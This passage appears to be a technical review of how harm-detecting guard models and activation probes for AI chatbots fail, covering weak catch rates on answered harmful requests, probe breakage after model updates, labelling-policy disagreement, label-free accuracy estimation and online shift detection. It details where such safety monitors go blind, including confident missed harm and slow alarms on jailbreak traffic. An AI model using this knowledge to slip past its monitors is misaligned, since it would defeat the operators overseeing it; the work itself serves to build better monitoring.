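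A filter adds little protection against harmful requests that the chatbot would refuse anyway, so it matters most for those the chatbot would answer. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) examines 105 harmful requests that a chatbot had answered. With a threshold that gave 0.1% false alarms on ordinary conversations, a guard model caught none of the 105. With 10% false alarms, it caught 68%. Two versions of the guard model with further training caught 47% and 60% at the 0.1% false alarm rate.

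An overall catch rate can hide this weakness. Suppose a chatbot refuses 95% of harmful requests and gives harmful answers to the rest. If its guard catches 94% of the refused requests but only 14% of the answered ones, the guard's overall catch rate is still 90%. A new chatbot that refused fewer harmful requests would let more harm through, even if the users and the guard stayed the same.

### A new version of the model behind a probe

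A probe depends on the activations of one particular language model, so updating that model changes the probe's inputs even if users send the same messages. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* that tiny changes of this kind break a harm model without any obvious sign.

They took 10,000 comments from the Civil Comments collection, half of them toxic, and converted each one into an embedding, a vector of about 900 or 1,000 activations scaled to length 1. They trained a logistic regression classifier on the embeddings from each of two Qwen models. They then simulated drift by altering the test embeddings rather than updating the language model, and kept the classifier fixed. A parameter σ set the size of the change.

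Sahoo and colleagues measured AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. AUC started between 0.85 and 0.90, changed little while σ was below 0.01, and was close to 0.5, the level of guessing, once σ passed 0.02. Accuracy fell to 51.7%, but average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. At 90% confidence, the classifier was right 56% of the time. They report that it was more than 80% confident in 72% of its errors.

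Their abstract equates σ = 0.02 with a change of about one degree in the embedding's direction. The formulas in their appendix give different angles for the three types of drift:

| Type of drift | Change to each embedding | Angle at σ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Add random noise of standard deviation σ to every coordinate | about 31° |
| Single direction | Add the same vector of length σ to every embedding | about 1.1° |
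| Rotation | Turn the embedding by σ × 90° | 1.8° |

Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 in each of 896 coordinates has a typical length of 0.02 × √896, or about 0.6. The embedding has length 1, so the noise is about 60% of its length, not 2%. The noise is also nearly perpendicular to the embedding, so adding it turns the embedding by about arctan(0.6), or 31 degrees. It is much less surprising for a classifier to fail after a change this large than after a turn of one degree.

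The single-direction result is harder to explain. Adding the same vector to every embedding shifts every score of a linear classifier by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same. Rescaling the embeddings to length 1 afterwards makes only a small difference. The AUC should therefore hardly change, yet Sahoo and colleagues report that it fell to around 0.5 for all three types at the largest σ. A constant shift could reduce accuracy that much by pushing most scores to one side of the threshold, but the published formulas do not explain the drop in AUC.

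Their explanation for the Gaussian case doesn't predict a collapse either. It assumes a typical score of 1 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.6, which would flip a typical prediction only about 5% of the time.

The confidence result supports a narrower conclusion than the one Sahoo and colleagues draw. On 10,000 messages, a fall in average confidence from 0.85 to 0.73 is far too large to be chance, so an operator who tracked confidence would notice a change, but would badly underestimate the loss of accuracy if they used confidence to estimate it. Sahoo and colleagues also conclude that instruction tuning makes a language model's embeddings harder to classify, but they compared a 0.6-billion-parameter base model with a 4-billion-parameter tuned model, so the difference in size could be the cause.

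Tests on real updates give more mixed results. Tsatsos applied his probes unchanged to two successors of each base model: the developer's chat model and a model trained on 800,000 samples produced with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. On XSTest, the AUC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027. In the DeepSeek successors, the activations for individual prompts had rotated by roughly 16° to 38°, similar to the 31° of the Gaussian drift. Evidently, real training moves activations in a more orderly way than independent noise does, and much of the movement doesn't affect the probe's score.

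A filter's behavior can change even when its AUC stays stable. At the default threshold, the base models' probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless OR-Bench prompts that sound dangerous. The same probes flagged 38% to 68% when applied to the DeepSeek successors.

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested smaller updates to two language models. Some used quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits. Others used LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights, or QLoRA, which does this on a quantised model. Duan counted a fall in AUC of 0.05 or more as a large drop.

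| Update | Median change in AUC | Probes with a large drop | Probes with AUC below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation, three kinds | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1% to 3% | 0% |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43% | 14% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 54% | 14% |

Harm probes lost a median of only 0.024 in AUC across all the updates, but their median catch rate at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by 10 percentage points. These medians include the quantisation updates, which barely affected the probes, so the typical loss after fine-tuning was probably larger.

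These results seem to conflict with those of Tsatsos, but the two studies used different data. Of Duan's four kinds of probe, the only one trained on XSTest was the most stable, with large drops in 8% of cases. Duan also tested the same six layers of each network throughout, whereas Tsatsos chose the layers that worked best on the training data. A developer can't assume that a probe for privacy violations, which had large drops in 57% of cases, will keep working after an update just because a probe trained on XSTest did.

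The damage is often repairable. Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models, fitted a map from the new activations to the old ones, and applied the original probe to the mapped activations. This repaired all 111 probes that needed it, though a probe counted as repaired if it regained half its lost AUC or rose above 0.70. Harm probes returned to an AUC of about 0.95, the same as before the update.

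Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, do without a fitted map by describing each text by the angles between its activations and those of 600 reference prompts. Every language model then has the same 600 coordinates, so a probe trained on one model can run on a completely different one. On the BeaverTails collection, the AUC was 0.95 on the original model and 0.86 after a transfer, with the source probe chosen by its performance on other models. The labels came from another guard model, Llama Guard 3, so these figures measure agreement with Llama Guard 3 and would not reveal mistakes that it shares with the probe.

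### Disagreement about what counts as harm

Benchmarks also differ in their labelling policies. *CourtGuard* (2026) points out that some judge a prompt alone while others judge it together with its answer, and that each defines harm differently. Its developers checked samples from several benchmarks and reversed labels that contradicted the policy they were testing. They stress that the original labels weren't necessarily wrong, since they may have followed a different policy.

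A change in labeling policy can look like a model failure. Suppose a second team relabels the 100,000 source messages in the recurring example under a stricter policy and counts another 2,000 of them as harmful. If the model flags 5% of these, the same rate as for benign messages, it catches 1,900 of 4,000 harmful messages instead of 1,800 of 2,000. The catch rate falls from 90% to 47.5%, and missed harm rises from 0.2% to 2.1% of traffic.

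These figures match those the new wording produced, although no message has changed. If the service must follow the stricter policy, this is concept shift and the missed harm is real. If only the benchmark uses the stricter policy, the low score doesn't measure how well the model enforces the service's own rules. The same doubt applies to the false alarms on OR-Bench, because Tsatsos used the benchmark's moderation labels to decide which prompts were harmless.

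*Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) draws on nine safety datasets and finds that translating their labels directly into one scheme adds errors. For the paper, three language models relabelled the whole corpus. The first pass accepted only labels on which all three agreed, which settled 20,133 samples. Unanimous labels are consistent, but they favour easy cases, and all three models may make the same mistake.

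Even under the same policy, guard models can differ because their developers chose different thresholds. *Poly-Guard* (2025) compares 19 guard models on data labelled under explicit safety policies, using their yes-or-no decisions because many commercial services do not return a score. A model with a low threshold can then appear better at catching harm than one that ranks messages just as well but flags fewer. Reporting the false-alarm rate alongside the catch rate shows this effect. Having the same people label samples from the old and new data under one policy would distinguish a change in the model's errors from a change in the labelling rules.

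## Estimating accuracy without labels

Because labelling new samples takes time and unlabelled messages are plentiful, researchers have looked for ways to estimate a classifier's accuracy on new data from its outputs alone. The best methods come within one or two percentage points of the true accuracy on many image benchmarks. They do worse on toxic comments and on kinds of input that were missing from the training data. Even a good estimate of overall accuracy reveals little about how often the classifier misses harmful messages.

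### Estimates from confidence

A classifier's confidence is the probability it assigns to its predicted label. The simplest accuracy estimate, average confidence, is the mean confidence on the target data. This estimate is correct if the model is calibrated on the target, but developers can calibrate it only on the source. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) points out that detectors tend to become overconfident after a shift, so the estimate is too high. In the embedding-drift study described earlier, average confidence ended up 21 points above accuracy.

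Difference of confidences accounts for overconfidence already present at the source. It estimates target accuracy by adding the change in mean confidence to the source accuracy. If a model has 80% accuracy and 86% mean confidence at the source, and 81% mean confidence at the target, the estimate is 80 − 5 = 75%.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed average thresholded confidence:

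1. Measure the model's accuracy on labelled source data that it was not trained on.
2. Choose the threshold t so that the share of source cases with confidence above t equals that accuracy.
3. Estimate the target accuracy as the share of unlabelled target cases with confidence above t.

Some wrong verdicts lie above the threshold and some right ones lie below it. Step 2 makes these two groups the same size on the source data, and the estimate is correct on the target data exactly when they are the same size there too.

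The table gives the average error of each estimate in percentage points, after calibration on the source data. The agreement method, explained below, compares the predictions of two models.

| Target data | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | Agreement | Thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, newly collected photographs | 6.9 | 6.1 | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
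| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 2.3 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| CivilComments (toxicity) | 11.0 | 11.0 | 16.7 | 7.1 |
| Living-17, new kinds of animal in each class | 26.1 | 25.7 | 23.5 | 11.4 |

Thresholded confidence gave the most accurate estimate in every row, but it was off by 7 points on toxic comments and 11 on new kinds of animal. The last row is the closest to a harm model applied to a new kind of harm. For most rows, Garg and colleagues thresholded the entropy of the predicted probabilities, which usually worked better than thresholding the top probability. With two classes, as in a harm model, both scores rank cases identically, so using entropy doesn't improve the estimate.

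### Estimates from agreement

Developers can also train two models on the same data with different random choices and take the share of target cases on which they agree as the accuracy of each. With two classes it is easy to work out when this is right, because the models disagree exactly when one of them is wrong. If each has error rate e and both are wrong on a share b of cases, then

disagreement = 2(e − b).

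The disagreement rate equals e only if b = e/2, which means the models share exactly half of their errors. If their errors are independent, the disagreement rate is nearly 2e when errors are rare, and the estimated accuracy is too low. If they make all the same mistakes, they never disagree, and the estimated accuracy is 100%.

Models trained on the same labels are likely to make the same mistakes, because they learn from the same annotation errors, lack the same examples and can pick up the same misleading cues. Suppose the chat service in the recurring example trains a second harm model with the same error rates, and the two models share half their errors of each type. At the source, they disagree on 5.1% of messages, which is also each model's error rate. When the new wording spreads, both models flag it at the same rate as benign text, so each catches 5% of the new harmful messages, and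 half of those catches coincide. The models still disagree on 5.1% of messages, but each model's error rate has risen to 6.9%.

One remedy is to add a second model trained on different data. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) combines the predictions of the model under test with those of a foundation model, a large model pretrained on broad data, and then applies a threshold chosen on the source data. This helps only where the second model correctly handles inputs that the first gets wrong.

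### Agreement-on-the-line

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, use agreement without assuming that it equals accuracy. On many benchmarks, networks with higher source accuracy also have higher target accuracy, and the points lie close to a straight line once both axes are rescaled. The rescaling, Φ⁻¹, turns a percentage into standard deviations of a normal distribution, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Baek and colleagues found that when accuracy follows such a line, the agreement between pairs of networks follows nearly the same one. An operator can fit the agreement line without target labels:

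1. Measure how often each pair of models agrees on source inputs and on target inputs.
2. Fit Φ⁻¹(target agreement) = a × Φ⁻¹(source agreement) + b.
3. Put a model's source accuracy into the same formula to estimate its target accuracy.

Suppose one pair of models agrees on 90% of source inputs and 80.3% of target inputs, and another pair agrees on 97% and 91.8%. Applying Φ⁻¹ to these rates gives two points, and the line through them has slope a = 0.9 and intercept b = −0.3. For a model with 95% source accuracy, Φ⁻¹(0.95) = 1.64 and 0.9 × 1.64 − 0.3 = 1.18, so its estimated target accuracy is Φ(1.18), or 88%.

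A refined version also uses each model's own agreement with the others on the target data, and needs at least three models. These can be snapshots from a single training run. Using snapshots gave average errors of 2.2 percentage points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 on ImageNetV2. The table gives errors in percentage points for larger collections of separately trained models. R² measures how closely agreement follows a line, where 1 is a perfect fit.

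| Target data | R² of agreement | Agreement-on-the-line, refined | Thresholded confidence | Plain agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.997 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 6.0 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.993 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 6.7 |
| Satellite images (fMoW-WILDS) | 0.995 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 9.0 |
| Tissue images (Camelyon17-WILDS) | 0.23 | 5.5 | 11.9 | 6.8 |
| Wildlife cameras (iWildCam-WILDS) | 0.42 | 5.0 | 12.1 | 7.4 |

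Camelyon17 contains tissue images from different hospitals, and models with the same source accuracy can have very different accuracy at a new hospital. An operator could have recognized this from the low R² without any labels, which is an advantage over the other methods.

However, a high R² does not guarantee that the accuracy estimate is right. If the standard of harm changes but the messages do not, every pair of models agrees as often as before. The line then fits perfectly, with a = 1 and b = 0, and estimated accuracy stays the same. Comparing the two harm models in the recurring example would also wrongly suggest that accuracy is unchanged, because they agree 94.9% of the time both before and after the new wording appears.

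*Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line* (Kim, Sun and colleagues, 2023) restates a theorem on when accuracy follows a line, for linear classifiers and two normally distributed classes. The line is exact if the shift only rescales the class means and the spread around them. Harm expressed in new wording would probably move the mean in a new direction, which the theorem does not cover.

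Kim and colleagues also found that test-time adaptation, which adjusts a model using unlabelled target inputs, restores many of the linear relationships that had failed. On Camelyon17, the R² of agreement rose from 0.15 to 0.97. On CIFAR-10 images with added noise, the error in estimated accuracy fell from 12.0 to 2.3 points. The estimate applies to the adapted model, so an operator who keeps using the original cost model still doesn't know its accuracy.

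### Foundation models and a wider benchmark

Developers now often build classifiers by briefly fine-tuning a foundation model, and classifiers built from the same base can be too similar for their agreement to indicate accuracy. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) compares three ways of making them differ: starting the final layer from random values, shuffling the training data, and training on different subsets. Only random final layers reliably made the agreement line match the accuracy line. With the image model CLIP on corrupted photographs, estimates using random final layers were off by 15% of the true accuracy, compared with 37% for shuffled data and 36% for subsets. Similarity between classifiers may also explain the large errors of plain agreement on Amazon reviews and toxic comments, where Garg and colleagues had fine-tuned a pretrained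 language model.

Agreement-on-the-line worked well on language tasks when the set of models had varied final layers and included several base models. For models trained to answer questions about Wikipedia articles and tested on Reddit posts, its accuracy estimates were off by 3.6%, compared with 19.1% for thresholded confidence. It failed on some image corruptions even where the linear fit looked strong. On one set of blurred images, the R² was 0.93, but the estimates were off by 66%, compared with 25% for thresholded confidence. The researchers had required an R² above 0.95 for their main comparison, and they warn against relying on this method alone.

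*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten estimation methods on 29 datasets with 1,444 trained models. It scored each method on how well it ranked the models by target accuracy, from 1 for a perfect ranking to −1 for a reversed one. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, thresholded confidence scored 0.95 and agreement-on-the-line 0.99. On CivilComments they scored 0.81 and 0.82, while difference of confidences scored −0.10. Thresholded confidence and agreement-on-the-line are therefore useful for choosing between toxicity classifiers, but a correct ranking does not show whether the best classifier is accurate enough. On Camelyon17, agreement-on-the-line scored −0.64, so a developer who followed it would have tended to choose the worse models.

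### Ten messages and two sets of true labels

All these methods can fail without any change in their inputs. Take the model with 80% accuracy and 86% mean confidence at the source, and suppose that the threshold t is 0.70. It then classifies ten target messages:

| Message | Confidence | Verdict | True label, case A | True label, case B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | Benign | Benign | **Harmful** |
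| 2 | 0.97 | Benign | Benign | **Harmful** |
| 3 | 0.95 | Harmful | Harmful | Harmful |
| 4 | 0.92 | Benign | Benign | **Harmful** |
| 5 | 0.88 | Benign | Benign | Benign |
| 6 | 0.81 | Harmful | Harmful | Harmful |
| 7 | 0.74 | Benign | Harmful | Harmful |
| 8 | 0.66 | Harmful | Harmful | Harmful |
| 9 | 0.60 | Benign | Harmful | Harmful |
| 10 | 0.55 | Harmful | Benign | Benign |

Seven messages have confidence above 0.70, so the estimated accuracy is 70%. This matches the true accuracy in case A, where the model is wrong only about messages 7, 9 and 10. The model is wrong about message 7, which is above the threshold, and right about message 8, which is below it, so the two errors in the count cancel out.

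Case B changes only the true labels of messages 1, 2 and 4. These messages might all contain the ambiguous phrase from the earlier example, which is a joke in case A and code for drug sales in case B. True accuracy is now 40%, and the model misses five harmful messages instead of two. The estimate is still 70%, because the messages, verdicts and confidences are the same. A second model's verdicts would also stay the same, so measuring agreement between the two models could not reveal the drop in accuracy.

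Garg and colleagues proved a general version of this. Suppose an operator knows the exact source distribution, including its labels, and the exact distribution of target inputs. The operator can determine the target accuracy of an arbitrary classifier if and only if this knowledge, together with assumptions about the shift, leaves just one possible P(y | x) at the target. If two possibilities remain, they differ on some inputs, and a classifier could give each of those inputs a label that is less likely under the first possibility than under the second. That classifier would have a higher error under the first, although the available data would be the same in both cases. So no estimation method works for every kind of shift.

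Two standard assumptions give different accuracy estimates from the same change in flag rate. The recurring harm model's flag rate rose from 6.7% to 9.25%. Under label shift, this rise implies missed harm of 0.5% and an error rate of 5.25%. Under a stable calibration curve, it implies missed harm of 0.19% and an error rate of 7.0%.

Each method picks one answer by adding an assumption of its own:

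| Method | What must hold at the target |
|---|---|
| Average confidence | Mean confidence equals accuracy |
| Difference of confidences | The gap between mean confidence and accuracy is the same as at the source |
| Thresholded confidence | Wrong verdicts above the threshold are as numerous as right ones below it |
| Agreement (two classes) | The models share half of their errors, on average |
| Agreement-on-the-line | Accuracy follows the same line as agreement |

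Covariate shift does not guarantee any of these. Garg and colleagues analysed a simple case in which one feature always determines the true label and the classifier also relies on a misleading second feature. Thresholded confidence is correct however often the misleading feature points the wrong way. But if the range of the first feature narrows at the target, the method overestimates accuracy, even though the true label of every input is unchanged. (Disagreement discrepancy also needs an untestable assumption, but it yields an upper bound on error instead of an estimate.)

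More unlabelled data would not help, and the problem can arise without a shift. *Toward a theory of Evaluability* (2026) argues similarly that, for a single distribution, every query on unlabelled points gives the same result under two possible true labellings if both fit the labelled sample.

### Missed harm behind confident verdicts

Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, studied three safety classifiers on two datasets of prompts and responses. They trained probes to predict whether a classifier's verdict violates the operator's policy, as applied by a language-model judge. They used separate probes for safe and unsafe verdicts because a wrong safe verdict misses harm, while a wrong unsafe verdict blocks something harmless. One version of the probes used the classifier's internal activations, and another used only its confidence score. For each version, the table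 shows the share of the classifier's missed harm that the probes found and how often the corrected verdicts matched the policy.

| Classifier and dataset | Missed harm found: activations / score | Verdicts matching policy: activations / score |
|---|---|---|
| Beaver, PKU-SafeRLHF | 81% / 70% | 92.0% / 88.6% |
| Llama Guard 3, PKU-SafeRLHF | 70% / 22% | 92.6% / 87.6% |
| WildGuard, PKU-SafeRLHF | 38% / 6% | 93.2% / 90.4% |
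| WildGuard, WildGuardMix | 29% / 3% | 94.5% / 93.2% |

In the last row, the two versions differ by only 1.3 points in overall accuracy, but one finds nine times as much missed harm as the other. Sandoval and Topcu explain that missed harm tends to occur in cases confidently judged safe, where the scores carry little information about it. Estimates based on confidence have the same weakness.

Averaging the activation probes' error probabilities gives a separate estimate of the error rate for safe verdicts, where an error means missed harm. Sandoval and Topcu prove that this estimate is correct on average as long as the probes remain calibrated to current traffic. They acknowledge that drift erodes this calibration, so they refit the probes on new labels after an alarm. The method also requires access to the classifier's internals. For commercial filters that do not give such access, *CorrectGuard*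 (2026) uses an external evaluator to estimate whether each decision is correct.

*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) instead proposes keeping the confidence scores but setting a separate threshold for each predicted class. In the recurring example, 0.2% of the messages that the harm model passes at the source are harmful, so the threshold for passed messages would lie just above the lowest 0.2% of their confidence scores. The estimate of missed harm would rise if the new harmful messages received low confidence scores, but not if their scores were as high as those of ordinary messages.

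One dataset in *ODP-Bench* directly tests whether these methods can estimate a catch rate. Its source is chest X-rays, and its target contains only women who are ill, so accuracy on the target equals the catch rate. Thresholded confidence ranked the models almost at random (0.05), and agreement-on-the-line scored −0.53. Yu and colleagues suggest that such failures arise when models learn misleading associations and become overconfident about particular groups.

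When harm is rare, even an excellent estimate of overall accuracy is of little use by itself. If the new wording spreads without changing the distribution of the harm model's scores, thresholded confidence still estimates accuracy at 94.9%, when the true figure is 93.1%. An error of 1.8 points would be good on most benchmarks, but missed harm has grown more than tenfold. Even knowing the exact accuracy would not show how much harm is missed. With 6.7% of messages flagged and 6.9% of verdicts wrong, missed harm could be anywhere from 0.2% of messages, if every flag is a false alarm, to 6.9%, if every flag is correct.

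Reviewing the flagged messages shows that false alarms make up 4.8% of traffic. Subtracting this from the total error of 6.9% gives the rate of missed harm, 2.1%. Any mistake in the accuracy estimate changes this result by the same amount. With the estimate of 94.9%, the total error appears to be 5.1% and missed harm only 0.3%, so a service with a limit of 1% would wrongly conclude that it was safe.

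## Detecting a shift while the model is running

An operator who cannot estimate how much harm the model misses can still check whether the traffic has changed since the model was last known to work. A monitor can do this continuously, without labels, and prompt a review soon after a change. However, many changes are harmless, and some harmful ones leave unlabelled traffic looking the same.

### From input to alarm

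Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, describes a monitor for harm models that works as follows:

1. Store a reference sample of the model's scores from normal traffic.
2. Keep the latest scores, for example 100 of them, in a sliding window that drops the oldest score whenever a new one arrives.
3. Compute a statistic for how much the window differs from the reference.
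4. Raise an alarm if the statistic exceeds a threshold chosen beforehand on traffic without a shift.
5. Respond, for example by sending more messages to human reviewers.

Leong's main statistic is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic. For each value x, it compares the share of each sample that scores x or less, and it takes the largest gap between the two shares:

D = max over x of |F_window(x) − F_reference(x)|.

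Suppose the reference scores are 0.02, 0.04, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.30, and the window contains 0.04, 0.35, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.90.

| x | Reference scores up to x | Window scores up to x | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 40% | 20% | 0.2 |
| 0.10 | 80% | 20% | 0.6 |
| 0.30 | 100% | 20% | 0.8 |
| 0.35 | 100% | 40% | 0.6 |

The largest gap is at 0.30, so D = 0.8. Even a gap this large is weak evidence with only five scores in each sample, because two samples of that size from the same distribution differ by 0.8 or more about 8% of the time. With 100 scores in each sample, a gap of 0.19 is enough to detect a shift in a single test at a 5% false-alarm rate.

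Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares embeddings instead of scores, so it can detect a change in wording that leaves the scores alone. It uses a similarity k(u, v) = exp(−‖u − v‖² / 2σ²), which is 1 for identical embeddings and close to 0 for distant ones:

MMD² = average k within the window + average k within the reference − 2 × average k between them.

Squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD²) is the sum of the average similarities within each of two samples, minus twice the average similarity between them. If the average similarity is 0.6 within each sample and 0.5 between them, MMD² is 0.6 + 0.6 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.2. With unlimited data, it is zero only if the two distributions are identical. To set a threshold, the operator can repeatedly split reference embeddings at random into two groups and record how large MMD² gets by chance.

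The classifier two-sample test trains a classifier, like the one used to estimate the HΔH-divergence, to tell window messages from reference messages. If it beats guessing on messages it wasn't trained on, the distributions differ. With 100 such messages from each set, guessing gives 50% accuracy with a standard error of 3.5 points, so 60% accuracy would be strong evidence of a shift.

### Testing after every message

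A test with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm in 20 independent uses, and a sliding window allows a new test after every message. Dividing the 5% among all the tests would be too strict, because neighbouring windows share most of their scores. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) makes the same point about naive corrections in general.

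Leong instead ran the monitor on 50 streams without a shift, recorded the largest KS statistic in each, and used the 97th percentile of these maxima as the threshold. In one experiment with windows of 100, this threshold was 0.29, compared with 0.19 for a single test. Such a threshold controls false alarms only over streams about as long as those used to set it.

Betting tests remove the limit on length. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, give each new observation a p-value, which is its rank among the earlier ones. As long as nothing changes, the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. An imaginary bettor starts with 1 unit of money and multiplies it after each observation by

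1 + ε(p − ½),

having chosen ε as −1, 0 or 1 before seeing p. With ε = −1, a p-value of 0.1 multiplies the money by 1.4 and a p-value of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. The average multiplier over evenly spread p-values is 1, so the game is fair. Mathematicians call the bettor's running total a martingale, because its expected next value equals its current value. If a shift makes every p-value 0.1, the total passes 100 after 14 observations.

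By Ville's inequality, the chance that the total ever reaches c without a shift is at most 1/c. If the chance were higher, the bettor could stop when the total reached c and make a profit on average, which is impossible in a fair game. A monitor that raises an alarm when the total reaches 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of raising a false alarm, however long it runs.

Prinster and colleagues also test a version that keeps adding new bets as data arrive. It detects shifts somewhat sooner but guarantees only a minimum average time until a false alarm. They set that minimum to 20,000 observations, which would be two days for a service with 10,000 messages a day.

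Leong applied a similar test to harm models, starting a new bet at every message and keeping the latest 50 running. It raised false alarms on 0% to 1% of streams without a shift, compared with 2% to 9.5% for the KS monitor. The streams reused the 500 reference scores, so new traffic might cause more false alarms. The betting test responded more slowly to gradual changes. When shifted prompts rose to 20% of traffic over 50 messages, it detected the change in 13% of streams for Llama Guard 3, while the KS monitor detected it in 97%.

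### Four harm models and five shifts

Leong's main experiment used the KS monitor on four harm models. DeBERTa and Text-Moderation are small classifiers with 86 million parameters, while Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma are language models with 8 and 9 billion. Each stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a shifted collection. The table gives the average number of shifted prompts before the alarm.

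| Harm model | Paraphrased harmful prompts | Singlish | Long conversations | Real jailbreaks | Optimised suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 28 | 32 | 25 | 24 | 37 |
| Text-Moderation | 35 | 33 | 30 | 25 | 25 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 70 | 94 | 47 | 42 | 28 |
| ShieldGemma | 86 | 83 | 44 | 28 | 28 |

The monitor raised an alarm in all 800 runs. In 694 of them (86.8%), the alarm came after the shift and the monitor raised no alarm on a matching stream without a shift. Leong calls this control-validated detection. The other 106 runs failed to meet this standard because of false alarms, not missed shifts.

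With a window of 100 prompts, the average delay was 39.7 prompts. It could hardly be much shorter, because each shifted prompt changes only 1% of the window. Reaching the threshold of 0.29 therefore takes about 29 prompts, even if every one of them scores higher than the whole reference.

The easiest shift to detect differs between models. Prompts with optimised suffixes took the longest to detect with DeBERTa but were among the quickest to detect with the two large models, so an operator who tunes a monitor on one harm model can't assume the same delays on another.

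False alarms are a bigger practical problem than delay. The monitor raised one on 2.0% of 500-prompt control streams for Text-Moderation and 9.5% for DeBERTa. A service with 10,000 messages a day handles the equivalent of 20 such streams. If the streams were independent, the service would have at least one false alarm on 33% of days with Text-Moderation and 86% with DeBERTa.

Those control streams contained one kind of traffic. Leong also built a harmless mixture of chat, code, creative writing and multi-turn conversations, on which DeBERTa's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Setting the threshold on the mixed traffic reduced the rate to 2.6%. Leong ran this test only with DeBERTa. Resetting the threshold this way needs no new labels if the operator has a period of traffic that is known to be normal.

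Leong warns that the benchmark measures how well a method detects a constructed change in scores, not a loss of accuracy. The prompts were all harmless before the shift and mostly harmful after it, so even a perfect harm model's scores would jump from low to high and set off the alarm.

The monitor raised an alarm on the long conversations, even though in two-thirds of them the harm model scored only the harmless text around the harmful passage. This happened because the test program cut each text to 1,000 characters.

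Real shifts also tend to involve a smaller share of traffic. In a simulation where the share of shifted scores stayed constant, the KS monitor detected the change in at least 80% of streams only when that share reached 20%. CUSUM, which adds up small deviations over time, detected a 4% share after about 930 messages. Its reliability on mixed traffic is unclear, because it raised false alarms on nearly every stream in one run and on only 6.6% of streams in another.

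### Separating harmful shifts from harmless ones

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) treats a shift as harmful if it degrades performance excessively compared with normal conditions. The size of the change in inputs is a poor guide to whether a shift is harmful. In *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026), images from both new sites differed greatly from the original ones, but the model's performance fell substantially at only one site.

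Several methods therefore look for signs that the model is uncertain about the new inputs. D3M (Nguyen et al., 2025) learns a probability distribution over the weights of a network's last layer instead of a single set of weights. It samples many versions of the layer, measures how often each version's prediction differs from the average prediction, and records the highest rate. Versions that fit the training data should give matching predictions on similar inputs but may differ elsewhere. D3M raises an alarm when the recorded rate for a new batch is unusually high compared with batches from the source.

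The table shows how often four methods using 50 unlabelled cases detected shifts that lower accuracy. Detectron also relies on disagreement, but it trains new classifiers for each batch and needs the original training data.

| Method | Heart disease, other hospitals | CIFAR-10.1 photographs | Tissue images, other hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 27% | 5% | 69% |
| Classifier two-sample test | 98% | 4% | 59% |
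| Detectron | 82% | 83% | 96% |
| D3M | 69% | 74% | 99% |

Both disagreement methods did far better on the photographs, where the inputs change only subtly. D3M also raised few alarms on hospital records that changed over several years with little loss of accuracy. Its results on the heart disease data varied widely, with a standard deviation of 33 points between runs.

In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) train a second model to predict the first model's errors. On labelled source data, they choose a cutoff for predicted error above which most cases have large actual errors. They then track the share of new cases above the cutoff and raise an alarm when it has clearly risen.

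With artificial shifts, the method caught 83% of the harmful ones, and 11% of its alarms were false. When income-prediction models were moved between US states and years, it caught 48% of the harmful shifts, and 2% of its alarms were false. The limit on false alarms holds only if the share of cases wrongly marked as likely errors does not grow. A harmless new topic would break this assumption if the error predictor performed poorly on it.

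Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, tested how well monitors avoid raising an alarm when a shift does little damage. They studied prior-fitted networks, which take a table of labelled examples as input and classify new rows without further training. Their monitor, CALD, briefly trains the network's last layers to fit some labelled source examples while contradicting the network's own predictions on the new batch. If the batch resembles the source, these goals conflict and the error on the labelled examples stays high. An unusually low error triggers an alarm because it suggests that the batch is different.

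They used seven shifts that reduced accuracy by more than 4.8 points and seven that did not. Averaging their published rates over each group gives:

| Monitor | Alarm on harmful shifts | Silence on harmless shifts |
|---|---|---|
| MMD | 94% | 17% |
| Model's confidence | 95% | 45% |
| GradOrth (uses gradients) | 76% | 64% |
| CALD on the TabPFN network | 77% | 47% |
| CALD on the TabICL network | 95% | 57% |

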